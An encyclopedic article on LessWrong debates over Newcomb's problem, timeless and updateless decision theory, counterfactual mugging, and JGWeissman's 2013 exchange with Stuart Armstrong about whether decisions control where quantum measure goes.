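# JGWeissman's LessWrong comments on timeless decision theory and Newcomb's problem

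## Newcomb's problem, three decision theories and JGWeissman's part in the debate

JGWeissman is a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and took part in its long argument over decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Their comments draw on timeless decision theory (TDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence researcher who founded the forum, developed TDT largely in answer to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that had split decision theorists into a causal and an evidential camp.

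### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a superintelligence, Omega, that sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. One box is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The person can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has predicted correctly in all hundred previous games.

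| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing the person does now can alter the contents. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines that the opaque box has no back, so a friend behind it can see whether the million is there but cannot signal. Whatever she sees, she knows that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more. Yet everyone who took both boxes in the past left with $1,000, while everyone who took only the opaque box left with $1 million.

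### The evidential and causal answers

Both camps rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the probability of the outcome given that one has done the act, P(O | A). Yudkowsky's plain-English version is to take the action you would be glad to hear you had taken. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whichever way the person chooses, and let dollars stand for utility. Then:

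- one box: $1,000,000p
- both boxes: $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At 51% they are still $510,000 and $491,000, so a predictor slightly better than a coin flip would raise the same difficulty as a superintelligence.

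Causal decision theory (CDT) requires a different probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the contrast briefly: the probability of an outcome must depend on the act causally, and not merely as evidence. Philosophers often write this as P(A □→ O), where the box and arrow mean "if A were done, O would result". Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. The choice has no causal effect on q, so the same q goes into both sums:

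- one box: $1,000,000q
- both boxes: $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. Omega's accuracy does not enter the calculation, so a causal theorist who thinks Omega is infallible still takes both boxes. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, the principle that an agent should choose an option that is better in every possible state of the world if the choice cannot affect which state is actual.

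### Solomon's problem

Agents who follow EDT get the million in Newcomb's problem, but causal theorists have a counterexample to the theory. Yudkowsky calls it Solomon's problem, after a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) about King Solomon. The better-known version is the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum and throat abscesses instead, because smoking really does cause lung cancer and readers find that hard to put aside.

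In the story, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age fifty, compared with 10% of people who do not. Researchers then discover a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. When they separate people by whether they carry the gene, they find that chewing gum is protective.

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
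| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

The story's figures are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but the pattern is clear. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, someone who conditions on the act, as EDT requires, expects about an 85% chance of death if they chew and about 15% if they don't, and so leaves the gum alone. This looks like a mistake, because abstaining does not remove the gene and gives up the gum's protection. The causal calculation holds the probability of the gene fixed at g, so chewing lowers the risk of death by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points for any g.

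Some defenders of EDT reply that a person who notices their own craving for gum already has the evidence about the gene, so chewing adds no further bad news (the "tickle defense"). However, they believe the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent who reasons this way would chew the gum but miss out on the million.

Nozick had asked one-boxers to say how the two cases differ. In each, the dominant act is evidence of something bad that it does not cause. Gibbard and Harper thought the structure was identical. Yudkowsky offers precommitment as a first sign that it is not identical. A causal theorist who could bind themselves to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction would do so, because the resolution would cause Omega to fill the box. The same theorist has no reason to bind themselves to avoiding gum, because doing so would not change whether they have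 the gene.

Two-boxers can accept all of this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people should commit to one-boxing if they can do so before the prediction, but adds that the commitment turns their later selves into automatons that no longer decide anything. So precommitment shows that the two problems differ, but it doesn't settle what a person who made no commitment should do once the boxes are in place.

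### How timeless decision theory works

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and also chewing the gum. According to his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it implements, along with the output of every other instance or simulation of that computation. The theory's methods come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation.

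Pearl represents a situation as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, one performs "surgery" on the graph. One sets that node by hand, ignores the arrows that lead into it, leaves everything else as it was and recomputes the variables downstream. Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, gives the example of finding out whether more people would have come to a beach last Wednesday had it been sunny. One keeps the day at Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, ignores the season that normally influences the weather, and reads off the number of visitors.

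An agent choosing between options also intervenes on itself, and its choice depends on which node it intervenes on. In causal decision theory (CDT), that node is the agent's physical act. Omega's prediction is not downstream of the act, so the intervention leaves the prediction unchanged and the agent takes both boxes.

TDT adds a node that ordinary causal graphs lack. Yudkowsky argues for it using two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Suppose you know the complete physical starting state of each. By the usual rules for causal graphs, your remaining uncertainty about one display should then be independent of your uncertainty about the other, because you have accounted for every common cause. But if someone tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you conclude that the Venus calculator shows the same. You were missing a fact of arithmetic, and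 Yudkowsky proposes to give that fact its own node, with an arrow to each display.

A decision is also the result of a computation whose answer the agent does not yet know. For Newcomb's problem the graph therefore has a node for the output of the agent's decision computation. One arrow runs from it to the agent's act. Another runs to Omega's prediction, because Omega predicted by working out what that computation would produce. The agent sets the node to "one box", recomputes everything downstream, sets it to "both boxes", recomputes again, and picks the option with the higher expected utility. In symbols, it chooses the A that maximises

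Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O),

summed over the outcomes O, with the rest of the agent's knowledge about the world held as background. "This computation" is the very one that is evaluating the formula. Yudkowsky uses a self-referential construction of the kind Kurt Gödel made famous, so that the agent can suppose an output without having to run itself inside itself forever.

If Omega's accuracy p comes from modelling the agent's computation, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p when the node is set to "one box" and $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p) when it is set to "both boxes". These sums and the threshold of 0.5005 are the same as in evidential decision theory. But the TDT agent reaches them by using a counterfactual, as a causal theorist would, and applying it to a different node.

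Because of that difference, the TDT agent chews the gum. Arrows run from the gene to abscesses and to whatever makes a person inclined to chew, but no arrow runs from the output of the person's deliberation back to the gene. The person first conditions on what they know about how their deliberation starts out, including any cravings. This "screens off" the gene, meaning that the result of the deliberation gives no further evidence about their DNA. Setting the output to "chew" therefore leaves g unchanged and lowers the risk of death.

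This is close to the tickle defense, but unlike that defense it doesn't lead to two-boxing. The two calculators' displays remain correlated even given full knowledge of the starting state, because they share an arithmetical result that nobody has yet worked out. Omega's prediction and the agent's act share a result in the same way. The gene and the chewing share only an earlier cause, which the agent's knowledge of its own starting state has already accounted for.

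A reader's comment under Salamon's post shows that TDT's answer depends on how the predictor works as well as on its track record. In the comment's example, Omega does not model anyone's reasoning and only checks for a coloured dot on the forehead. A red dot marks people with a brain defect who answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot marks everyone else. Omega's track record could be as perfect as in the original game, but the output of the agent's computation has no influence on the dot, so a TDT agent with a working brain takes both boxes.

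### Where the theory was unfinished

Yudkowsky admitted that TDT came with no general method for drawing the graph. It was unclear how to include computations that are only loosely correlated with one's own, or that reason about one's own in the abstract without simulating it. In practice, whoever describes the problem decides which arrows to draw, and much of the disagreement about TDT is about whether a given arrow belongs in the graph. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) objected to this step, specifically the rule that the agent treats its choice as fixing every computation that depends on its own.

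The trouble was worse in games between several reasoners. One reader replied to Yudkowsky by describing a tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. You submit a program to play against Omega's entrants, which run TDT and calculate that they are equally likely to meet one another or your program. If you submit a CDT program, they calculate that cooperating is worth 2.5 on average (5 against their own kind, nothing against yours) and that defecting is worth 1, since their own kind would then defect too. They cooperate, your program defects, and you get 6, whereas a TDT program would have got you 5.

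Yudkowsky answered that he had built TDT for dilemmas in which Omega responds only to what you choose, while these opponents respond to how you choose. He wrote that the question of who "acts first" when each player's strategy depends on the other's was still open. This is a substantial concession, since the theory was designed for problems like Newcomb's, with one predictor and one chooser, rather than for games between two clever players.

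Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, had already proposed a rival in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent picks the policy that is best by its prior probabilities, without first discarding the possibilities its observations rule out. The two theories lead to different choices in cases such as counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks you for money after you have lost a coin toss.

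### JGWeissman's part

For its first few years, TDT existed mostly as blog posts and the arguments in their comments. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that a proper account would take a small book he had no time to write. When the paper reached LessWrong's readers, one complained in *Open Thread September, Part 3* that it was 111 pages long and that they had started skimming after about 25. Anyone who wanted to know what the theory implied for a new case had to work it out in public with other commenters.

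Most people on LessWrong favored one-boxing. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a 2013 LessWrong post, nearly everything the forum had published on decision theory argued for one-boxing or assumed it, whereas philosophical training is associated with a shift towards two-boxing. Philosophers still disagree. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects functional decision theory, the successor to TDT, and Pruss (2025) asks whether the regret a one-boxer would feel makes two-boxing rational or only shows that one-boxing is not.

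JGWeissman's own posts on LessWrong concern cryonics, meetups and the practice of rationality, so their views on decision theory have to be found in their comments. The forum's listing of these, *All of JGWeissman's Comments + Replies*, includes two extended exchanges on the subject. In one, JGWeissman draws on Yudkowsky's essay "Timeless Control" to argue with Stuart Armstrong about whether a decision controls which possible world gains weight. In the other, JGWeissman and the game theorist James Miller disagree about how two rational players should play a small game. Both exchanges appear to date from 2013 or later. Many archived copies of the threads from 2009 to 2012 omit commenters' names, so JGWeissman's arguments in those copies can't be reliably identified.

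## The case for one-boxing and the harder case of counterfactual mugging

No comment from 2009–2012 on Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging has turned up under JGWeissman's name, so the arguments here are from other people, mostly LessWrong commenters. They disagreed about whether a plan that was worth having is still rational to carry out once doing so does no further good.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

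Both sides agree that one-boxers usually leave richer. According to the dominant view among decision theorists, as reported in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, this only shows that Omega rewards irrational dispositions. The philosopher Richard Chappell made a related argument on LessWrong in August 2010 about a person who ignores threats. If other people can tell that you will ignore any threat, whatever the consequences, they gain nothing by threatening you, so the disposition is good to have. But if someone still threatens to do something terrible unless you hand over something trivial, ignoring them is a disaster. Chappell concluded that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational, which is what two-boxers believe about one-boxing.

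SilasBarta, another commenter, replied that Omega rewards the predicted choice, not the reasoning behind it. Someone who takes one box because they misread the rules gets the million, just as a TDT agent does. The game would be rigged against rational people if Omega scanned their brains and withheld the money from anyone who reasoned well, but Omega doesn't do this.

This doesn't answer Chappell's example, because people who make threats also respond only to what they expect you to do. A better reply is that the person in the example already knows the deterrent has failed, while someone facing a closed box has no sign that Omega mispredicted their choice.

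That answer fails if both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is rational in this version because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box gets a million. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose paper Schwarz was criticising, judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent, so they recommend taking one box here too.

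Schwarz also notes that being able to bind yourself in advance would help in many other situations, including some puzzles about infinity and some sequences of decisions in which certain agents otherwise face a sure loss. A two-boxer can therefore treat Newcomb's problem as another such case.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is realistic

A commenter called Perplexed, who doubted that CDT loses in some situations, asked whether those situations resembled real ones and which channels of information the other agents could use. Another commenter replied that Omega only has to predict with more than 50.05% accuracy, which seemed fairly realistic to them. Nate Soares, in *Notes on can you control the past*, imagines a weaker predictor, Omicron, who cannot work out what you would draw but easily works out whether you will one-box. Omicron only needs a copy of the procedure you use on one simple problem,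 not a copy of you with all your memories and sensations.

Coelho (2025) objects on different grounds in *Against Newcomb*, arguing that Newcomb's problem departs so far from reality that it cannot apply to practical situations. Coelho criticizes a 2011 post by SilasBarta that lists problems supposedly sharing its structure. In each, you can get some larger benefit only if you are willing to harm yourself in some of the possible outcomes.

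LessWrong's usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the traveller only if the driver expects them to pay on reaching town, when they will no longer have a reason to. This could happen, since the driver only has to be a fair judge of character. But a driver who judges by the traveller's face may be doing something closer to checking for a coloured dot than to modelling a decision. The less the driver's guess depends on how the traveller decides, the weaker TDT's reason for paying becomes. Coelho's complaint is too sweeping, but it is fair to ask how often human predictions depend on the decision in the way TDT requires.

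### Games that a TDT agent loses

SilasBarta's reply suggests that a fair test of decision theories depends only on what you do and what Omega predicts you will do. Yudkowsky used a similar standard in his 2010 paper. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post, describes two games that seem fair in this sense but in which a TDT agent does worse than a CDT agent.

In the first problem, Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent playing this game. If the simulated agent took one box, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, regardless of who is choosing now. A TDT agent knows that its own choice will match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

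In the second game there are ten boxes, and each player may take only one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1, which is certain to hold the money. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be 1%.

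Some readers answered that you can make any theory lose by naming it in the problem. One invented Alphabetic Decision Theory, whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and an Omega that pays them for following it. But that Omega pays people for their theory, while the payout in the two games depends on which boxes a player takes.

Another reader made the stronger objection that the two agents don't really face the same problem, because the CDT agent knows it isn't the simulated agent and the TDT agent can't be sure. Another variant removes this difference by having Omega toss a coin to decide which kind of agent to simulate. The TDT agent still takes one box and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000.

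The TDT agent could not have done better by copying the CDT agent. If TDT agents took both boxes, the opaque box would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000. So an agent can make the best choice open to it and still earn less than an agent that follows another theory. This is awkward for one-boxers, because two-boxers say the same about themselves in Newcomb's problem. Given these games, defenders of TDT cannot rely only on the fact that one-boxers end up richer. They also have to show that the two-boxer could have had the million, which reopens the dispute over what a choice can affect.

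### Counterfactual mugging

A one-boxer expects to find a million dollars in the box, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the person who acts on the better plan gets nothing. Omega, which is completely honest, tells you that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

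| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy, with an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If you had known about the game then, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay. But you first hear of it after the coin has landed. Nesov adds that you will never meet Omega again, and that the coin lands tails in nearly all quantum branches, so you can't console yourself that another version of you is collecting the money.

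A TDT agent updates on what it has observed, then considers what follows from each possible output of its computation. In counterfactual mugging, it has observed that the coin landed tails. Its output still determines what Omega predicted, but that prediction affects the payout only on heads, which the agent has ruled out. The agent refuses to pay because, by its calculation, paying would only lose it $100.

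In another LessWrong example, Omega tosses a coin and has you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of you that would have seen the other result. Omega knows what that version would have chosen. A TDT agent cooperates because its output also determines the other version's choice, which affects its own payoff. So a TDT agent can consider a counterfactual copy of itself, provided the copy's choice affects its payoff in the actual world. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays Omega gets nothing in return in the actual world.

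Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory under which an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, which surprised a reader who had assumed that TDT covered it. One participant suggested separating evidence about how the world works from evidence about which path through it you have taken, and choosing the best policy for the whole structure. After four hours they reported that they couldn't turn the idea into a useful formalism. Others pointed out that you can make a TDT agent pay by adding the right dependencies to its graph or by having it care about counterfactual worlds, but then whoever sets up the problem has supplied the answer.

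### How an updateless agent decides

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and observations and returns a string Y, its decision. For each possible Y, the agent considers what would happen in every world it initially thought possible if S returned Y when given X. It weights those worlds by their prior probabilities and picks the best Y. The agent uses X to identify the situation it is responding to, but not to rule out worlds.

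In counterfactual mugging, X includes Omega's announcement that the coin came up tails. In the heads world, Omega makes its prediction by computing what S would return given the same X. Returning "pay" therefore loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world, so the agent pays.

Wei Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating and said he had only made it easier to follow. Yudkowsky replied that Wei Dai might have solved one of his open problems, with startling consequences. For example, suppose a coin flip decides where you wake up. On tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and an enormous number wake up in green rooms. Most people who woke up in a red room would take it as overwhelming evidence of tails, since on heads nearly every copy sees green. An updateless agent acts as though the probability of tails were still 50%.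 Someone who adopts UDT to pay Omega also has to accept results like this.

### Arguments over paying

A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. In that case, Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000, but you refused to pay $100 when it simulated asking you. You would then wish you had been the kind of person who pays, and being that kind of person means paying when asked. Another commenter answered that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and you have lost. This repeats Chappell's disagreement with the one-boxers, except that the person choosing now knows they have lost.

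Other readers tried to make paying feel natural. In one story, a neighbor spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, picks the wrong one and asks for the money back. Most people who replied said they would pay. But the story differs from Nesov's because you will go on living near your neighbor, and the neighbor's winnings would not have depended on a prediction that you would repay a loss. Yudkowsky argued that most people agree to pay Omega if it is a regular feature of the world and often makes such offers. But paying then earns real money over time, so their agreement is little evidence for paying in Nesov's single encounter.

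A more serious objection concerns a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. One reader replied that once Omega is standing in front of you, there is little reason to worry about No-mega. But an updateless agent still has to count the worlds in which No-mega turns up instead. The example doesn't refute UDT, but the $4,950 depends on prior beliefs about which predictors exist, and UDT doesn't supply those beliefs.

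Critics also said the argument from averages is circular. Its reason for caring about the heads world is that paying does better on average, but that average already includes the $10,000 from the heads world. A defender replied that anyone thinking about the problem today hasn't yet faced the toss and can choose a policy now. That is a good reason to commit today, but it doesn't apply to someone who first hears of the game after losing the toss.

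One defender of paying proposed a symmetrical game, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse always get nothing. But a TDT agent that treats the two requests as the same problem can pay here without giving up updating, because it gets the $10,000 in the world it is actually in. The example counts against ignoring counterfactual copies altogether, but it doesn't show that you should pay when only they would have benefited.

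Later critics posed a case with higher stakes, called Bomb, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses. You can see a live bomb in the left of two boxes, and taking the right box costs $100. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box, and its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your reputation doesn't matter.

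Functional decision theory, the successor to TDT, recommends taking the left box, because someone who would take it even on seeing a bomb almost never sees one. If your life is worth V dollars, always taking the left box costs V/10²⁴ dollars on average and always taking the right box costs $100, so the left-box policy is better unless V is more than 10²⁶. But the person in the story can see the bomb, and following the recommendation will kill them.

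Soares defends these theories by arguing that a decision procedure controls the future each of its instances faces, including instances inside a predictor. On that view, the bomb is a rare result of a procedure that nearly always does well. These theories can instead be read as advice about which commitments to make. The $4,950 is then a good reason to become someone who pays Omega, but it gives a person who made no commitment and has already seen tails no reason to pay. Chappell said something similar about dispositions in 2010.

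## Does a decision control which world gains weight? The exchange with Stuart Armstrong

An updateless agent pays Omega for the sake of a world it knows it isn't in, because that world still has weight in its calculation. In November 2013 JGWeissman argued with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about the possibility that worlds gain weight as time passes. Armstrong had raised it in a LessWrong post, *Another problem with quantum measure*, published by 18 November. By 22 November, the date of JGWeissman's last comment in the exchange, they were arguing about whether anyone in a deterministic universe controls anything.

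### A universe that keeps gaining measure

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly branches, and each branch has a weight called its measure. Physicists normally fix the total at 1, so when a branch splits, its successors share its measure. Armstrong imagined instead that the measure of our whole universe grows by 50% a day. As a half-serious explanation, he suggested that there are many other universes in chaotic, random states, and that now and then one partially tunnels into exactly the same state as ours. From then on it would evolve as ours does and add to our measure.

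People inside such a universe would notice nothing. But if someone weighted each benefit by the measure of the world where it occurs, and never rescaled the total measure back to 1, they would have to keep putting pleasures off. The same pleasure would count 17 times as much a week from now as today, and almost 192,000 times as much after 30 days. Armstrong concluded that a faint smile on the last human's face would outweigh all the joy of the trillions of people before them.

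Armstrong's theory can have this effect even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose you can have 4 units of pleasure now or 3 later, and you give the theory a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. If the later pleasure is at least 66 days away, waiting has the higher expected value. One commenter compared this to Pascal's mugging, a problem in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the expected value. Another argued that a universe with shrinking measure is far more likely, so its effect should outweigh the effect of growth. But shrinkage can only reduce the weight of the future towards zero, so it can't cancel the huge weight that comes from the small chance of growth.

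Other writers have reached similar conclusions from ordinary many-worlds physics. *Ethics in Many Worlds* uses a toy model in which every world splits each day, so later benefits occur in more copies. In *Many-worlds implies the future matters more*, Jeff Kaufman advises people who accept the interpretation to judge charities mainly by their future effects. But the toy model counts branches. If the copies split the measure of the original world, a later benefit has no more total weight than a present one. Armstrong avoided this problem by supposing that measure itself grows.

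### JGWeissman's example

JGWeissman objected that if chaotic universes can tunnel into our present state, they can also tunnel into nearby states, including those that would have followed from a different decision. Most of the measure of the world in which a sacrifice pays off would then come from chance, not from the sacrifice. Armstrong protested that he wasn't proposing a serious theory of physics. JGWeissman replied that the physics was an aside and that, even on Armstrong's assumptions, people should decide by the measure they affect, which does not grow.

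To show this, JGWeissman imagined a person with two options in a world of measure M. Option A leads to world WA, which immediately yields 4 utilons (units of utility) per unit of measure. Option B leads to world WB, which yields 3 utilons per unit of measure at a later time T. By time T, random fluctuations have added 10M of measure to each world.

| | WA's immediate benefit | WB's later benefit | Total |
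|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 4 × M = 4M | 3 × 10M = 30M | 34M |
| Choose B | 0 | 3 × 11M = 33M | 33M |

Armstrong counted 4M for A and 33M for B. He had pictured people enjoying their utilons as they arrived, like chocolate bars. JGWeissman answered that the example already allowed for this, and that Armstrong had left out the 30M that arrives in WB even if the person chooses A. The choice adds either 4M or 3M, as it would without fluctuations. If the fluctuations add K to each world, the totals are 4M + 3K and 3M + 3K, so A is ahead by M whatever the value of K.

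Armstrong then compared the choice to a crossroads, where someone who decides to go left for good reasons sends almost all their measure left. Likewise, after a decision for A, WB would exist with only the tiniest measure. JGWeissman agreed about the original M but not about the other 10M, which never passes through the crossroads. JGWeissman is right given the mechanism in Armstrong's post, because a chaotic universe can tunnel into WB without anyone having chosen B.

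### Doubling instead of adding

Armstrong said he had meant something else. In *Another problem with quantum measure*, he explains that measure grows in proportion to its current size, so a branch with measure M at time 0 has 2M at time 1. If the branch splits into parts with measures N and N′, those parts grow to 2N and 2N′.

This rule changes the result of the example. Option A still yields 4M at once, but option B sends M into WB, where it doubles to 2M before anyone enjoys the benefit, so B yields 3 × 2M = 6M and is better. If a fraction ε of the measure ends up in the world the person didn't choose, A yields 4M + 2εM and B yields 6M − 2εM, so B is still better as long as ε is below one half.

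JGWeissman argued that if all worlds gain measure, the gain happens independently of anyone's decision. That is true of a fixed gain of 10M, but with doubling, only the rate is independent of the decision. The amount each world gains depends on how much measure the decision gave it. Compound interest works the same way, since a bank may pay the same rate on every account, but a customer still decides how much interest each account earns by choosing where to put the money.

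But doubling doesn't follow from Armstrong's story about tunnelling. There is no reason for chaotic universes to tunnel more often into a branch because it already has more measure, so they would add similar amounts to WA and WB. Proportional growth would need some other mechanism, which Armstrong didn't offer.

His conclusion also depends on never rescaling the total measure. Another commenter pointed out that this total is arbitrary, so raising it changes nothing physical. Someone replied that our universe would still grow relative to everything else, which matters in many decision theories. Yet if every branch of our universe doubles, each keeps the same share of our universe's measure. Someone who counts only those shares compares 4 with 3 again and chooses A. Armstrong had aimed his post at theories that don't rescale, so rescaling avoids his problem but doesn't reveal a mistake in it.

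### Which worlds gain measure, and why

JGWeissman called Armstrong's model "underspecified" because it left open which worlds gain measure and why. JGWeissman argued that if all worlds gain measure, the effect should make no difference to a decision. If only the world that the decision leads to gains measure, something has to pick out that world, and it can do so only by reproducing the chain of causes that produced it, including the decision.

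JGWeissman then cited the "generalized anti-zombie principle" from Yudkowsky's arguments against philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness). JGWeissman took it to imply that a process in which the same things happen for the same reasons contains the same conscious people. Whatever picks out the chosen world would therefore already contain its inhabitants, and their experiences should count from the start. The extra 10M then has to be included before the first benefit arrives. Option A yields 4 × 11M = 44M and option B yields 3 × 11M = 33M, so A is again the better choice.

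This is a good objection to Armstrong's count of 4M against 33M, in which the extra 10M somehow appears only in the chosen world. It is much weaker against doubling. A law that doubles every branch applies regardless of which branch someone chose, just as uranium decays at the same rate regardless of how it got where it is. Such a law doesn't require a second copy of the decision or of the people affected by it.

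### The demon and "Timeless Control"

Armstrong tried to explain his position with a choice between ice cream now and chocolate later. A Laplacian demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the world and can calculate what follows, could have deduced the conclusion you'd reach by looking at your brain. So from the universe's point of view, Armstrong said, you aren't choosing anything or moving measure anywhere.

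He didn't think this made deliberation pointless. You can't know your decision before you make it, so you reason as if it settles which world will exist. You still have to weigh ice cream before the growth in measure against chocolate after it, even though one of the two is already impossible.

JGWeissman replied, "The logical structure of my decision still controls what world gets the measure." In support, they quoted Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay *Timeless Control*, which answers the claim that nobody can control a future that physics determines.

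Yudkowsky suggests that such people picture something writing down, at 6:00, both your 7:00 decision to switch on a lamp and the lamp's state at 7:02. A causal graph of this picture has one arrow from the past to your decision and another from the past to the lamp, but none from your decision to the lamp. In this picture, the lamp would have come on even if you had decided differently.

He finds two faults with this graph. First, causes act on their immediate surroundings in space and time, so no arrow can jump from 6:00 to 7:02 without passing through 7:00. Second, no one can calculate the lamp's state at 7:02 from the state of the world at 6:00 without also calculating your decision. The correct graph has arrows from the past to the decision and from the decision to the lamp, so changing the decision changes the lamp.

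So the state of the world at 6:30 can have determined everything afterwards, and it can still be true that the water would not have spilled if you hadn't dropped the glass. The first statement describes history as a whole, as if from outside time, while the second describes cause and effect within it. *Timeless Control* also distinguishes controlling the future from changing it. A lamp can change from off to on between 7:00 and 7:02, but its state at exactly 7:02 never changes. Controlling that moment means determining what happens in it. Yudkowsky adds that people still credit someone who rescued three toddlers from a fire, even though the rescue is in the past and can't be altered. He asks why a fixed future should show a lack of control if a fixed past doesn't.

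One reader answered that a superintelligence might someday explain everything people do in terms of atoms, and that "control" would then vanish. Yudkowsky replied that explaining something is different from explaining it away. Rainbows still exist even though optics explains them.

Applying this to the demon, JGWeissman argued that it would have to reproduce your decision to give measure to the world you will choose, so your decision would still settle the result. Armstrong replied that the demon isn't giving measure to anything; every branch has its measure multiplied. For an outsider who knows what everyone will do, he said, nobody's choice determines where the measure goes. For someone who doesn't yet know their own decision, he thought the answer depended on their decision theory and how it treats measure.

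Armstrong is right that his model needs no demon to select. But he can't also deny that choices affect where measure goes, because his case for saving depends on the kind of control that JGWeissman was defending. The only reason to wait for the chocolate is that choosing it puts your measure into a world where it will double before you eat. That choice determines where the extra measure ends up in the same sense that dropping a glass determines where the water ends up.

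His description of the chooser as merely ignorant of what they will do also leaves out deciding, which *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues is distinct from predicting your own act, although both leave you with a view of your future. A prediction rests on evidence about what is likely, while a decision rests on your reasons for acting. Someone choosing a dessert compares ice cream with chocolate and doesn't usually look for evidence about which one they will pick.

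### What this has to do with timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky wrote "Timeless Control" more than a year before he outlined TDT in public, but in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he lists it among the places where he had already explained the theory's view of choice. His example there is upbringing, which helps determine which person makes a decision, although the decision is still up to that person. In TDT's terms, upbringing is part of the computation's starting state. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the agent's calculation as severing the output from that state. The agent can then compare several possible outputs, even though only one will occur in a deterministic world.

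On this view, the demon is in the same position as Omega. The demon's forecast and your act both depend on the output of your computation, so an accurate forecast doesn't take away your control. That is what JGWeissman meant by the "logical structure" of a decision.

TDT doesn't settle who was right about measure. If chance adds 10M to each world, no arrow runs from the agent's computation to that addition, just as none runs to the gene in the chewing-gum problem. If branches double, an ordinary causal arrow runs from the act to the later measure of the chosen world. A CDT agent would draw the same arrows and make the same choices as a TDT agent, because nothing in either version of Armstrong's universe responds to a prediction of the agent's choice.

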